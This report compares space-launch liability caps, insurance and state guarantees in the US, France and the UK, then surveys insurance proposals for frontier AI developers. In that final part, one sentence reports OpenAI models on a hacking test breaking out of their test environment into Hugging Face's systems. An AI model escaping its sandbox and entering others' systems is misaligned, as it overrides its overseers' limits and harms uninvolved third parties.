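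The Act doesn't fix the level of the cap either. Moylan had complained that the Bill gave no indication of how the cap would be determined. The regulator still chooses the figure for each licence. The €60 million cap for standard missions is a policy that a government could change without going back to Parliament, so investors, though now assured of a cap, don't know how high it will be in ten years' time.

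### The wider review

Hendy told the Lords that the government was committed to improving the 2018 Act and its regulations, and that liability and insurance were of the utmost concern to the industry. In November 2025 the CAA warned applicants that its guidance might change because the government was still reviewing the insurance and liability requirements.

The review covers questions the 2025 Act didn't address, including how much insurance an operator needs in each phase of a mission and what alternatives to insurance the government should accept. The CAA can already accept a parent company's guarantee, for instance, but there are no detailed rules on when it should.

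Planned re-entry is probably the most pressing gap. In November 2025, the government had not decided what insurance a company needs when it deliberately brings a satellite or used rocket stage back to Earth, or how long cover should last for stages that stay in orbit. The standard 30 days of cover would end long before many of those stages fell, and the operator's indemnity would continue uninsured.

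## Who pays what when the same accident happens under each law?

Suppose a licensed rocket falls on a town in another country and causes $500 million of damage. The operator's insurer pays the first $60 million to $100 million, depending on where the rocket took off, and the launching state usually pays the rest. But the operator can owe most of the $500 million if the victims sue it instead of asking their government to claim from the launching state.

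In this comparison of the three laws, one dollar equals one euro and the FAA has set the maximum probable loss (MPL) at 100 million. The French and British operators have a liability cap of 60 million, and each operator holds exactly the insurance its licence requires. (A real British launch normally has a cap equal to its modelled insurance requirement, which may be lower than 60 million. A lower cap would move the difference from the insurer to the state.) The rocket takes off from the state's own territory, the operator has followed its licence, and the victims can prove all their losses. The American guarantee covers roughly 4 billion above the insurance. Amounts in the tables are in millions.

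### The town's government claims from the launching state

Under the Liability Convention, the launching state owes the full amount without proof of fault, whether the damage is 500 million or 5 billion. The table shows who bears the cost once the state has recovered what it can.

| Law | Damage | Insurer | Operator's own money | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 100 | nothing | 400 |
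| United States | 5,000 | 100 | nothing to 900 | 4,000 to 4,900 |
| France | 500 | 60 | nothing | 440 |
| France | 5,000 | 60 | nothing | 4,940 |
| United Kingdom | 500 | 60 | nothing | 440 |
| United Kingdom | 5,000 | 60 | nothing | 4,940 |

France recovers its 60 million through the recourse claim in Article 14 of the Space Operations Act. The insurer can't refuse to pay on the ground that the claim comes from the state rather than a victim, because Article L176-5 of the Insurance Code, in the translation on French Business Law, makes it liable in both cases. The United Kingdom recovers the same amount through the operator's indemnity.

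The American figures are less certain because the government owes foreign states the whole loss, but its guarantee to the operator has a limit. The U.S. Code gives the government no express claim to recover the loss above that limit from the operator.

For the 500 million accident, the missing recourse claim probably makes little difference. The operator's policy has to protect the government, so the insurer pays the first 100 million. The government had already offered to cover the other 400 million under its guarantee.

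In the 5 billion accident, 900 million is above the guarantee. The government could try to recover it through the indemnity clause in the FAA's cross-waiver forms, but only if the operator signed the clause, is legally liable itself and has 900 million. Otherwise the government pays as much as 4.9 billion.

The clause could also work against the operator. If the guarantee doesn't cover treaty claims, as a literal reading suggests, the operator could owe the government 400 million after the smaller accident and 4.9 billion after the larger one. The FAA doesn't seem to read the law this way, but a company's lenders might want more assurance than that.

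### The victims sue the operator

The result changes most for the United Kingdom if the townspeople go to court and win the full amount.

| Law | Damage | Insurer | Operator's own money | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if Congress pays in full | 500 | 100 | nothing | 400 |
| United States, if Congress pays in full | 5,000 | 100 | 900 | 4,000 |
| United States, if Congress pays nothing | 500 | 100 | 400 | nothing |
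| United States, if Congress pays nothing | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 | nothing |
| France | 500 | 60 | nothing | 440 |
| France | 5,000 | 60 | nothing | 4,940 |
| United Kingdom | 500 | 60 | 440 | nothing |
| United Kingdom | 5,000 | 60 | 4,940 | nothing |

French law gives the same answer as before, because the state guarantee starts where the recourse claim stops.

The British result depends on where the damage happened. The Space Industry Act caps what victims can claim and makes the state pay them above the cap, but both rules seem to apply only to claims under section 34, which doesn't cover damage in a foreign town. So if a rocket from Shetland hit a Norwegian town and the residents sued the company for negligence, the company would have neither a cap nor a state guarantee. It would owe 440 million on top of its insurance and would very likely go bankrupt. If Norway claimed from the United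 Kingdom instead, the company's insurer would pay 60 million and the company nothing. The Act's designers presumably expected foreign victims to use the Convention, but the victims don't have to.

In the United States, foreign victims must sue in federal court, because section 50914(g) gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over claims from licensed launches. For the government's guarantee to apply, the operator must notify the government of the lawsuit and let it take part in the defence. The Secretary of Transportation must also approve any part of a settlement to be paid with public money. France has a similar rule.

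If Congress approved only the 1.5 billion allowed in a compensation plan, the operator would still owe 3.4 billion after the 5 billion accident.

An American operator can reduce its dependence on Congress by buying more insurance than the FAA requires. Insurers and brokers told GAO in 2012 that the market could generally offer about $500 million per launch, and one insurer thought $1 billion might be possible. With an extra $400 million of cover, insurance would pay for all of the smaller accident. At the prices brokers quoted then, that cover would cost up to $4 million per launch. It would make little difference in the $5 billion accident, which far exceeds what insurers were willing to cover.

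The victims also have to choose their route early, because a lawsuit blocks a Convention claim for the same damage and could easily outlast the one-year deadline for presenting one. If the townspeople sued in the United States and won, but Congress wouldn't pay, it might be too late for a Convention claim. They would then collect 100 million from the insurer plus whatever the operator had. Going through their own government looks safer, if it is willing to bring the claim and pass on the money.

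### What changes if one fact changes

The next table shows how much the state could demand back after paying 500 million to a foreign government. The figures include the insurer's share and do not account for whether the operator could afford the rest.

| Change to the example | United States | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Wilful misconduct by the operator | 500, if it signed the FAA's clause | 500 | 500 |
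| Launch from a distant country | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Careless collision in orbit, years after launch | no express right | 60 | 60 |
| Launch without a licence | no express right | 500 | 500 |

If the operator caused the accident deliberately (wilful misconduct), it loses its protection under all three laws. The foreign government still collects 500 million from the launching state. Victims who sue can collect only what the operator has, plus any insurance that still pays out.

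The laws differ more over conduct that falls just short of intentional fault. Suppose a launch director knowingly ignores a wind limit in the licence, hoping nothing will go wrong. A French operator would probably keep its liability cap, since only intentional fault removes it. A British operator would lose its cap, because it caused the damage by breaking its licence. An American operator would keep the government guarantee unless a court decided that ignoring the limit was wilful misconduct.

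The American rules also differ on whose misconduct bars government payment. Under the statute, the government can't pay any part of a claim that results from wilful misconduct by the licence holder. The FAA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations refers to misconduct by "the party seeking payment". If the launch company had acted wilfully and the victims also sued an innocent valve maker, the FAA's wording would let the government pay the valve maker's share. The statute would bar that payment, and a court would presumably follow the statute.

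If the operator launches from another country, that country is a launching state too, and the town's government can claim the full 500 million from either country. The American guarantee still applies. GAO found that it covers every FAA-licensed launch by a US company, including those overseas. A French operator that launches from outside the European Economic Area keeps its cap but loses the state guarantee, so it could owe victims 440 million above its insurance. The British operator's position hardly changes, because it had no guarantee covering foreign victims.

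Suppose instead the operator's satellite hits a foreign satellite worth 500 million in orbit, several years after launch. If the operator was careless, its state owes the other state 500 million under the Convention.

French and British operators would each owe their government up to €60 million in a standard case. Chambers and Partners gives the British limit as £60 million, but the regulator's guidance gives it in euros, which makes it about £10 million lower. If the satellite's owner sued the operator, neither state's guarantee would help.

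The United States has no tier of insurance or guarantee for this accident, because the FAA licenses launches and reentries but not what satellites do in between. GAO described this as a gap in 2012. One insurer it interviewed wanted the FAA to oversee the whole flight so that everyone would know who was liable, but two launch companies saw no need. GAO added that giving the FAA this authority might require the government to bear more of the cost of accidents.

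If the launch were unlicensed, all three states would still owe the foreign government 500 million, since a launching state is liable whether or not it approved the launch. France can reclaim all of it from the operator. The United Kingdom can too, because its law requires anyone who carries out a spaceflight activity to indemnify the government, and there is no licence to cap the amount. Launching without a licence is also a crime there, punishable by fines or imprisonment.

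American law is weakest when a launch is unlicensed. The guarantee covers only licensed activities, so the company gets no help, but the insurance requirement and the FAA's indemnity clause also come with the licence. The government would therefore have no insurer or contract to rely on and would have to base its claim on ordinary law. The civil penalty is at most $100,000 for each day of a violation. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service reports that the FAA proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX in 2024 for allegedly breaching its licence on two launches. The FAA would probably stop most unlicensed launches before they happened, so this gap in the law is unlikely to cost taxpayers money.

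### How other countries would split the cost

The Chinese and Russian guarantees, like the French one, have no upper limit. On GAO's figures from 2012, those two countries would have split the cost of the same accident as follows:

| Launch | Insurer | State, if damage is 500 | State, if damage is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 400 | 4,900 |
| Russia, Start rocket | 80 | 420 | 4,920 |
| Russia, Soyuz or Proton rocket | 300 | 200 | 4,700 |

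GAO took these amounts from studies published in 2002 and 2006, so they may be out of date. It left out India because its sources conflicted. In the smaller accident, Soyuz and Proton operators would have had to carry three times as much insurance as the American operator in the example. In the larger one, if the victims sued, the American operator and its insurer would pay 1 billion even with full support from Congress, while the Russian insurer would pay 300 million.

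European countries have mostly followed France. According to *French national space legislation*, laws around the world have copied France's 60 million figure in various forms. Austria's Outer Space Act of 2011, for example, requires at least €60 million of insurance, although Austria has no launch site. France chose the amount for large rockets flying from Kourou, and there's no obvious reason it should suit a small Austrian satellite.

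Italy's first general space law, Law 89 of June 2025, sets a higher figure. It requires insurance of €100 million per accident, with lower amounts for less risky operations. In the example, an Italian insurer would therefore pay as much as the American one.

According to Chambers and Partners, the UK Space Agency's consultation proposed replacing the single cap for satellites with one that varies by mission, and lowering insurance requirements for operators that do more to avoid leaving debris. Chambers' *Space Law 2026* (2026) describes France's framework as broadly stable, although a planned EU Space Act could affect it.

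National laws also differ on whether they give victims new rights against the operator. Chassot and colleagues found that Austria, Belgium, Finland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom dealt mainly with the state's recourse claim and with insurance, while Denmark and France also set rules for victims' claims. The study dates from June 2021, a month before the British rules on strict liability took effect. Where a country has no such rules for victims' claims, townspeople who sue must rely on ordinary negligence law, so the Convention matters even more to them.

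Denmark also prohibits launches from its territory and by Danish operators, so the accident in the example couldn't result from a legal Danish launch. Denmark can still become a launching state when a Danish company buys a launch elsewhere.

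## Has sharing the risk this way worked?

As far as anyone has reported, no commercial launch has caused third-party losses above the operator's insurance, so no government has had to pay under its guarantee. The arrangement has cost taxpayers almost nothing and hasn't prevented a boom in launches. Nobody knows how well it would compensate the victims of a large accident.

### The claims record

GAO found in 2012 that no third-party claim from a commercial launch anywhere in the world had ever reached a state guarantee. According to the FAA, insurers had not paid any third-party claims on US commercial launches. The known losses came from government flights. An Air Force launch failure in 2006 caused about $30 million in property damage, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 caused about $1.2 million.

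Launches have since become far more common. Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, in *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, count 730 FAA-licensed launches between January 1989 and September 2024, nearly half of them after the start of 2021. There still seem to be no reported claims above an operator's insurance.

SpaceX's Starship, the most powerful rocket ever built, has brought smaller complaints. The law firm Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance* describes broken windows and damaged cars in Port Isabel, Texas, after the rocket's first flight in April 2023. In January 2025 another Starship broke up over the Caribbean. The FAA said it knew of no injuries and was checking reports of property damage on the Turks and Caicos Islands (Fortune, 2025). Jalopnik's *Latest Starship Explosion Trashes Poor Caribbean Island* mentions at least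 one such report. Nobody appears to have published what SpaceX paid, if it paid anything.

The islands are a British territory, so the United Kingdom could have claimed compensation from the United States under the Liability Convention, but there is no sign that it did. After the FAA raised its limit on Starship launches from five to 25 a year, the United Kingdom wrote to an American diplomat about the danger from later flights, ProPublica reported. The Convention's one-year deadline for claims over the January 2025 debris has probably passed.

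Mexico may be the next country to make a claim. YAC News' *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (2026) reports that Starship debris has reached a beach where turtles nest, and that the Mexican government may try to have the Texas launch site moved. A claim for cleaning up the beach would raise the question of whether clean-up counts as property damage, as the claim over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 did.

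A claimant also has to show that the debris caused the damage, and the evidence may be hard to get. For *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained the report that SpaceX gave the FAA after the January 2025 break-up. SpaceX had used videos from cruise ships and a holiday resort to count and track the falling pieces. The FAA blacked out the information showing where they fell, which a homeowner with a damaged roof might need to support a claim.

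In the largest known dispute, 80 people who own 53 homes near SpaceX's Texas launch site are suing the company over damage that they blame on noise from repeated Starship tests (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The alleged damage includes cracked foundations, burst pipes and warped floors (Popa, 2026, *80 Texas residents are suing SpaceX*). Even if each home had lost $200,000, the total would be under $11 million, far below the insurance that the FAA typically requires. The homeowners haven't received a judgment yet, and they are opposing SpaceX's request to pause discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence (Law360, *Texas Homeowners Say SpaceX Stalling In Rocket Noise Suit*).

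Small claims may never become public, because a company that pays for a cracked window has no reason to announce it. In California, Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Launch Related Damage Claims* gives instructions for sending photographs and a description of the damage directly to SpaceX's insurance department.

The absence of claims does not prove that there has been no harm. *More than a Wing and a Prayer* (Brennan, Kousky and Macauley, 2009), an economic analysis of the American scheme, cites news reports that rockets veering off course in China killed large numbers of people in the 1990s. The Chinese government disputes the numbers. Most of the victims were presumably Chinese, so the Convention would not have covered them.

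### What an unused guarantee can show

The American record shows that serious accidents are rare, insurers will sell the required cover and companies can afford it. It can't show whether Congress would approve the money, how long victims would wait for it or whether the FAA requires enough insurance, because only a large accident would test these.

The lack of casualties so far also doesn't show that liability made launches safe, because the FAA limits the risk directly. In 2009, according to Brennan and colleagues, a launch could go ahead only if its expected number of casualties was no more than 30 in a million. At that limit, 1,000 launches would produce 0.03 expected casualties in total. With this rule enforced, no casualties would be expected so far, whatever the liability law.

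Geography also helps. GAO noted that orbital rockets launch from sites away from dense cities and fly over the ocean. If a rocket strays, safety officers or onboard systems can destroy it before it reaches people.

Government launches offer a rough comparison with private ones, because the government insures itself and no private operator is liable. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that hundreds of US space launches, mostly government ones, had taken place without injuring the public. By contrast, falling aircraft and their debris killed about eight people on the ground per year between 1964 and 1999. If launches have been equally safe for the public with and without private liability, liability probably isn't the reason they are safe.

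The January 2025 break-up fits this explanation. According to Jalopnik, the FAA said the risk to any member of the public had not exceeded its one-in-a-million limit on any Caribbean island. Nobody was hurt, but the rule concerns casualties and does little to protect property, so people whose property is damaged have to rely on liability law.

The past record may also be a poor guide to the next decade, because it comes mostly from smaller rockets with long flight histories. SpaceX made 165 launches in 2025, 157 of them with boosters that had flown before (Miami Herald). *Starship reaches orbit for first time as engine shutdown raises underwriting questions* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit only in September 2026, on its 14th test flight and despite an engine failure. According to Vogell and Philip, SpaceX plans up to 76 Starship launches a year, and the FAA has warned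 that rocket launches could "significantly reduce safety" for aeroplanes.

The easiest claim on the guarantee to imagine is probably one for an airliner brought down by debris. If 200 people were on board, their deaths alone would count for $600 million at the FAA's value of $3 million per casualty, which is more than the most insurance the FAA can require.

### How much insurance will the market sell?

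In 2012, insurers and brokers quoted GAO a limit of $500 million per launch, which reflected their willingness as much as their ability. Only a few insurers sold the cover, and one broker said that no launch company had ever tried to buy more. Space liability premiums came to about $25 million a year worldwide, so one $500 million claim would have used up 20 years of premiums. Insurers said that a loss on that scale could threaten their solvency.

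The price, about 1% of the cover, was therefore low for the buyer but possibly unstable. Some insurers and brokers expected a large loss to quickly raise prices and reduce the available cover, perhaps below what the FAA requires. The requirement would then fall too, so the state guarantee would start at a lower level. The government could end up carrying more of the risk just after an accident had shown that the risk was larger than people thought. One expert instead expected the available cover to grow, since higher prices might attract new insurers.

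Nobody has tested either prediction for third-party cover, but the larger market that insures satellites against loss gives some idea. Most of the recent evidence on space insurance concerns this market:

- The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) reports that one failed satellite, SpainSat NG2, raised the share of 2025 premiums that insurers paid out in claims from about 15% to about 75%. Insurers still made money, prices kept falling and theoretical capacity grew by more than 15% in a year. The loss came too late in the year to affect the insurers' commitments for 2026, however.
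- The law firm Taylor Wessing describes an insurer, Brit, that left the direct market altogether after a period of heavy claims.
- Feng (2026), in *Who pays when rockets explode?*, reports that a wave of Chinese insurers has started to cover rockets and satellites.
- Sellers (2026), in *SpaceX's million-satellite license*, puts the capacity of the market at well under $1 billion, just as the US communications regulator has approved up to a million new SpaceX satellites.

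Insurers seem to stay in the market after a moderate loss in a good year, but several bad years can make them leave. It is unclear how they would respond to a $500 million liability claim, which would be much larger than any the liability market has paid.

The amount of cover insurers can offer for a single launch also differs from what they can offer the whole industry. In 2024 the FAA's industry committee doubted that every operator could get $300 million to $400 million of cover. This is compatible with what GAO heard, because an insurer that will risk its capital on a few launches a year may be less willing to do so on hundreds.

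### Does a cap make operators less careful?

Lord Moylan raised the problem of moral hazard when the House of Lords debated the British cap, and Brennan and colleagues have analysed it formally for the American scheme.

Suppose an extra inspection costs $300 and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in a million. It would save society an expected $1,000, so it's worth doing. But if the operator and its insurer pay only the first $100 million, they save an expected $100, and the operator has no financial reason to do it.

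Brennan and colleagues point out that the same thing happens to the government, which also affects the risk. It pays only for losses above the insurance, so it has no financial reason to prevent smaller ones. In 2009 the Air Force ran most launches and decided when to destroy an errant rocket. It could set narrow limits on how far a rocket could stray, which protected the public but increased the chance of destroying a good one.

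In the model, each side chooses how much to spend on care, and one side's care can partly replace the other's. Splitting the liability makes total care too low. One side may take more care to make up for the other, but at least one takes less than it should.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that the government should cover all third-party losses if the company took proper care, and none if it didn't. The British rules come closest to this, because an operator can lose its liability cap through gross negligence or a breach of the licence. They acknowledge two problems with their rule. It works only if the government can judge afterwards how careful the company was, and it leads to too many launches, because a careful company pays for none of the remaining risk.

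One reply from defenders of caps is that the regulator decides how careful operators have to be. If the FAA or the CAA enforces a detailed licence, the company has little freedom to skip the $300 inspection. This reply is strong where the rules cover the risk and inspectors can see what the company does, but weaker for a new rocket that its builder understands better than the regulator does.

Operators also want to avoid their own losses. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, states that the company doesn't typically insure its satellites, payloads or rockets, so it bears the full cost when one fails. SpaceX also warns investors that failures could delay future licences. An inspection that prevents a rocket from exploding over a town therefore protects both the public and the company. But their interests can conflict, for example when a cheaper route passes over more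 people.

The last reply is that unlimited liability would only produce bankruptcies. A launch firm with $20 million of assets loses $20 million whether its accident causes $100 million or $1 billion in damage. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof: it can't pay the damages a court could award, so they don't fully deter it. For a small firm, removing the cap would add little deterrence and might scare off lenders.

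The bankruptcy argument is weaker for a large company, which could pay far more than its required insurance and would lose real money if it had to. It is weakest for SpaceX, which made 375 of the 730 launches that Tolliver and colleagues count. None of the three countries bases its cap on what the operator could afford to pay.

### How large is the subsidy?

A state that promises to pay for an operator's accidents gives the operator something of value even if it never pays, which is why the European Commission treated the French guarantee as state aid. The American promise doesn't appear as a cost in the budget because, according to GAO, the government records no obligation until Congress appropriates the money.

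The guarantee's estimated value depends heavily on whose probabilities one trusts. Brennan and colleagues multiplied the FAA's threshold of 1 in 10 million by the original guarantee of $1.5 billion and got an expected value of at most about $150 per launch. With the guarantee now at roughly $4 billion, the same calculation gives at most about $400 per launch. For the 217 licensed operations in 2025, that comes to about $87,000, a trivial sum.

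Insurers would charge an operator up to $4 million per launch for the extra $400 million of cover that the market could sell, which is 10,000 times as much as the $400. Premiums pay for more than expected losses, so the expected cost to taxpayers is surely well below $4 million. But the operator still saves whatever premium it would otherwise have paid.

Brennan and colleagues found it puzzling that the industry lobbied so hard for something worth $150. They suggest that companies may be extremely averse to catastrophic losses, or may think, perhaps reasonably given how short the launch record was, that the risks are orders of magnitude higher than the government does.

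The guarantee has also proved hard to withdraw, as such guarantees often do. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability, and meant it to last ten years. By 2009 it had renewed the Act five times. The US government's backing for terrorism insurance was also meant to be temporary, but Congress has kept extending it. Critics see this as proof that industries don't give up subsidies. It's equally possible that private insurers will never cover catastrophic losses, in which case the expiry dates were always unrealistic.

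The FAA listed several alternatives in 2002, including trust funds, insurance companies owned by the operators, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens. A pool like the nuclear industry's, in which every reactor operator contributes after an accident, would keep the cost within the industry. But in 1988 there were too few launch companies to fund a pool, and now one company conducts so many of the launches that it would mostly be insuring itself.

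### Would Congress pay?

Operators can't rely on the American guarantee when they plan, because it depends on a vote and has an expiry date. Tolliver and colleagues describe this as a common complaint.

The usual reply is that Congress would pay in practice, and some insurers told GAO they expected it to. Brennan and colleagues agree, citing the economist Robert Litan's observation that American governments have always helped uninsured and underinsured victims after major disasters.

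This prediction is based on hurricanes, whose victims are American voters, so it is less convincing for a launch accident abroad. Congress would also decide after the facts were known, so it might be less sympathetic to a company that looked careless, even though the statute excludes only wilful misconduct.

### Do companies launch where liability is lowest?

Governments often justify caps and guarantees by pointing to foreign competition, as Congress did in 1988, the Conseil d'État in 2006, and ministers and MPs in the British debates. If companies do choose countries based on these protections, states have a reason to keep lowering the amount operators pay.

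Most of the evidence comes from companies that benefited from the American guarantee. Launch firms told GAO that ending it would raise their costs, which they would pass on to customers. Two customers said they might choose a foreign rocket if American prices rose. Several customers worried that third parties could sue them if their satellite contributed to an accident, and said that other countries' guarantees would protect them. GAO concluded that the effect of ending the guarantee was unknown.

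The prices customers quoted suggest liability costs were a small factor. A similar launch cost about $40 million to $60 million in China, $80 million to $100 million in France and $120 million in the United States. Buying an extra $400 million of insurance would have added at most about 3% to the American price. Customers said they chose mainly on price and reliability, and the American price was already higher than its competitors' by much more than 3%.

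Later changes in launch shares also count against the idea that guarantees decide where companies launch. Between 2002 and 2011, US companies made about 17% of the world's commercial launches, against 43% for Russia and 24% for France, and in 2011 they made none. By 2024, American commercial providers made nearly 60% of all launches worldwide, both commercial and non-commercial, although the American guarantee was still weaker than the French and Russian ones. SpaceX's cheap, reusable rockets explain the reversal much better than liability law does.

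The guarantee may still have been useful. Every launching country may need to offer one to avoid losing business, even if offering a better one wins no more. There is no way to check, because no major launching country has tried doing without a guarantee, apart from two gaps of about two weeks in the American one.

States haven't steadily undercut each other either, since most European countries copied France's figure and Italy chose a higher one.

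### Nuclear payloads

Nuclear payloads would strain the arrangement most, because they could cause very expensive contamination without hurting many people. Until now, American nuclear power sources have flown on government missions, where the government carries the risk. Tolliver and colleagues expect private companies to want nuclear power for bases on the Moon and Mars and for deep-space travel.

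Ordinary liability policies usually exclude nuclear contamination. If an operator couldn't buy separate cover at a reasonable price, victims would depend on Congress for all their compensation.

The Price-Anderson Act offers a better-funded model. Each large reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance. Above that, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the cost, up to $158 million per reactor plus a small surcharge, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Unlike the space guarantee, this scheme has paid claims. Since 1957, people have filed 243 claims and insurers have paid $522 million. The costliest accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, accounted for $71 million, so operators have never had to share costs above the insured amount.

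The Act also lets the Department of Energy cover its contractors for accidents with nuclear material outside the United States, and Tolliver and colleagues think the government could extend this protection to space launches. The department has historically covered up to $500 million per accident abroad. Under the Liability Convention, a foreign state could demand the full cost from the United States, so if an accident contaminated a city, the government and the operator could end up arguing over billions that neither scheme covers.

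## Which proposals would apply layered insurance to frontier AI developers?

Several scholars and insurers want frontier AI developers to carry compulsory insurance, with other developers or the government paying for larger losses. Most of them take the idea from American nuclear power law. None appears to use space law as a model, although it has much the same layers. No government seems to require such insurance yet, and in 2026 developers couldn't buy much of it.

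### The nuclear scheme

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurers wouldn't cover commercial reactors at a price utilities could afford, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The first layer of coverage is ordinary insurance, as it is for space launches. Every reactor operator in the country contributes to the second layer, which the space laws lack. If an accident at one plant cost $5 billion, insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would owe about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors.

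*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer and notes that it has made a modest profit from the scheme so far. Strictly, the Act caps liability at the top of the second layer and leaves Congress to decide what to do about damage above the cap. Victims of a very large reactor accident would therefore depend on a vote in Congress for further compensation, as would victims of a large American launch accident.

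Supporters of the scheme value its effect on safety as much as the money it provides. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that nuclear insurers pool their capital in one company, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. The institute once took warnings that had been ignored to a utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

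CSIS warns that the comparison between nuclear power and AI has limits. About a hundred reactors operate at known sites under one regulator, whereas tens of thousands of businesses use AI models, and one defect could cause losses at thousands of them at once. This is a good reason not to copy the scheme for everyday business losses. The difference matters less for the catastrophes that most of the proposals target, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a regulator could easily find them.

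### What cover can developers buy?

Many businesses are insured against AI harms simply because their policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have started to remove it. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax have all filed for them.

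A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG has no current plans to do so. But exclusions can be very broad. W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation of AI use might be enough to remove cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

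Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Developers need far more. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, about three times the average insurance that the FAA required for a single launch in 2012.

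Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. According to its prospectus, its insurance didn't cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The prospectus also warns investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored using a captive, an insurance company that a firm sets up and owns to insure itself. A captive can help a firm plan, but the money is still the firm's own unless the captive buys cover from other insurers. If an accident bankrupts the developer, the captive may have little extra money for victims.

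Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Such terms don't bind third parties, who also have no contractual promise to rely on.

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for $100 million worth of computing to improve the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study in September.

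Illinois and New York now require frontier developers to obtain outside audits, but not insurance. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so victims must rely mostly on national law. China published guidelines in March 2026 that make AI a priority for specialised insurance, but they seem to encourage insurers to offer cover rather than oblige developers to buy it.

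### Strict liability up to a high cap

Trout's first 2024 paper proposes making frontier developers liable for harm from "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target. An AI-run attack on a national power grid would probably qualify even if engineers stopped it after one town lost power.

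The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, so victims could claim only from it, not from businesses that used its model. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent an accident at the lowest cost, especially as models act more independently and their users understand them less. French space law also channels claims to the launch operator.

Developers would have to insure this liability, and the law would cap it. Trout answers the objection that a cap creates moral hazard much as defenders of launch caps do, by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what any company can lose. If the cap is well above the developer's assets, it weakens deterrence very little, and the compulsory insurance gives victims more to collect.

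The cap would also keep premiums affordable. Trout suggests that raising it much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than take more care.

This answer works less well for Alphabet and Microsoft, whose market values are in the trillions of dollars. A $200 billion cap could protect them from losses that they could pay. Trout's cap is still far less generous to industry than France's usual cap of €60 million for a launch.

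Trout also argues that insurance should be compulsory because the developers who most underestimate the risk are likely to move fastest and win the market. Even an optimistic developer would have to pay an annual premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

### A fee for the government's promise

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for disasters that would be too large for any insurer. Any developer training a model above a certain threshold of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, would pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover the liability for such disasters.

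The fee would depend on the risk. A government agency would put a cost on each type of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. If the survey put the chance that a training run would lead to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. (These figures are invented.)

Developers would want to give low estimates, so Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. People tend to think that others share their views, so someone who believes the risk is high will expect more high answers than the rest of the group does, and will therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly. Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent, and could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting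 its fee.

Trout contrasts this with the fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover. Each fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator who ran a plant more carefully did not pay less. None of the three space guarantees seems to carry a fee.

The fees could pay for safety research, through a formula that gives more to projects with many contributors. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the formula would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing to a $4 million contribution from a single developer. The formula is meant to stop developers from waiting for their rivals to pay for research that benefits all of them.

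The survey method rewards experts for honest answers even if they are inaccurate, so the fee will be wrong if most experts misjudge the risk. Trout accepts that both the survey and the funding formula need more testing. The government also could not pay for a disaster that destroyed the country, so for the most extreme risks the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training runs.

### Three tiers, or insurance alone

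Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes a more conventional scheme with three tiers:

1. Developers of frontier models must buy private liability insurance.
2. The industry runs a shared pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe.
3. The federal government reinsures the extreme losses, meaning that it insures the insurers.

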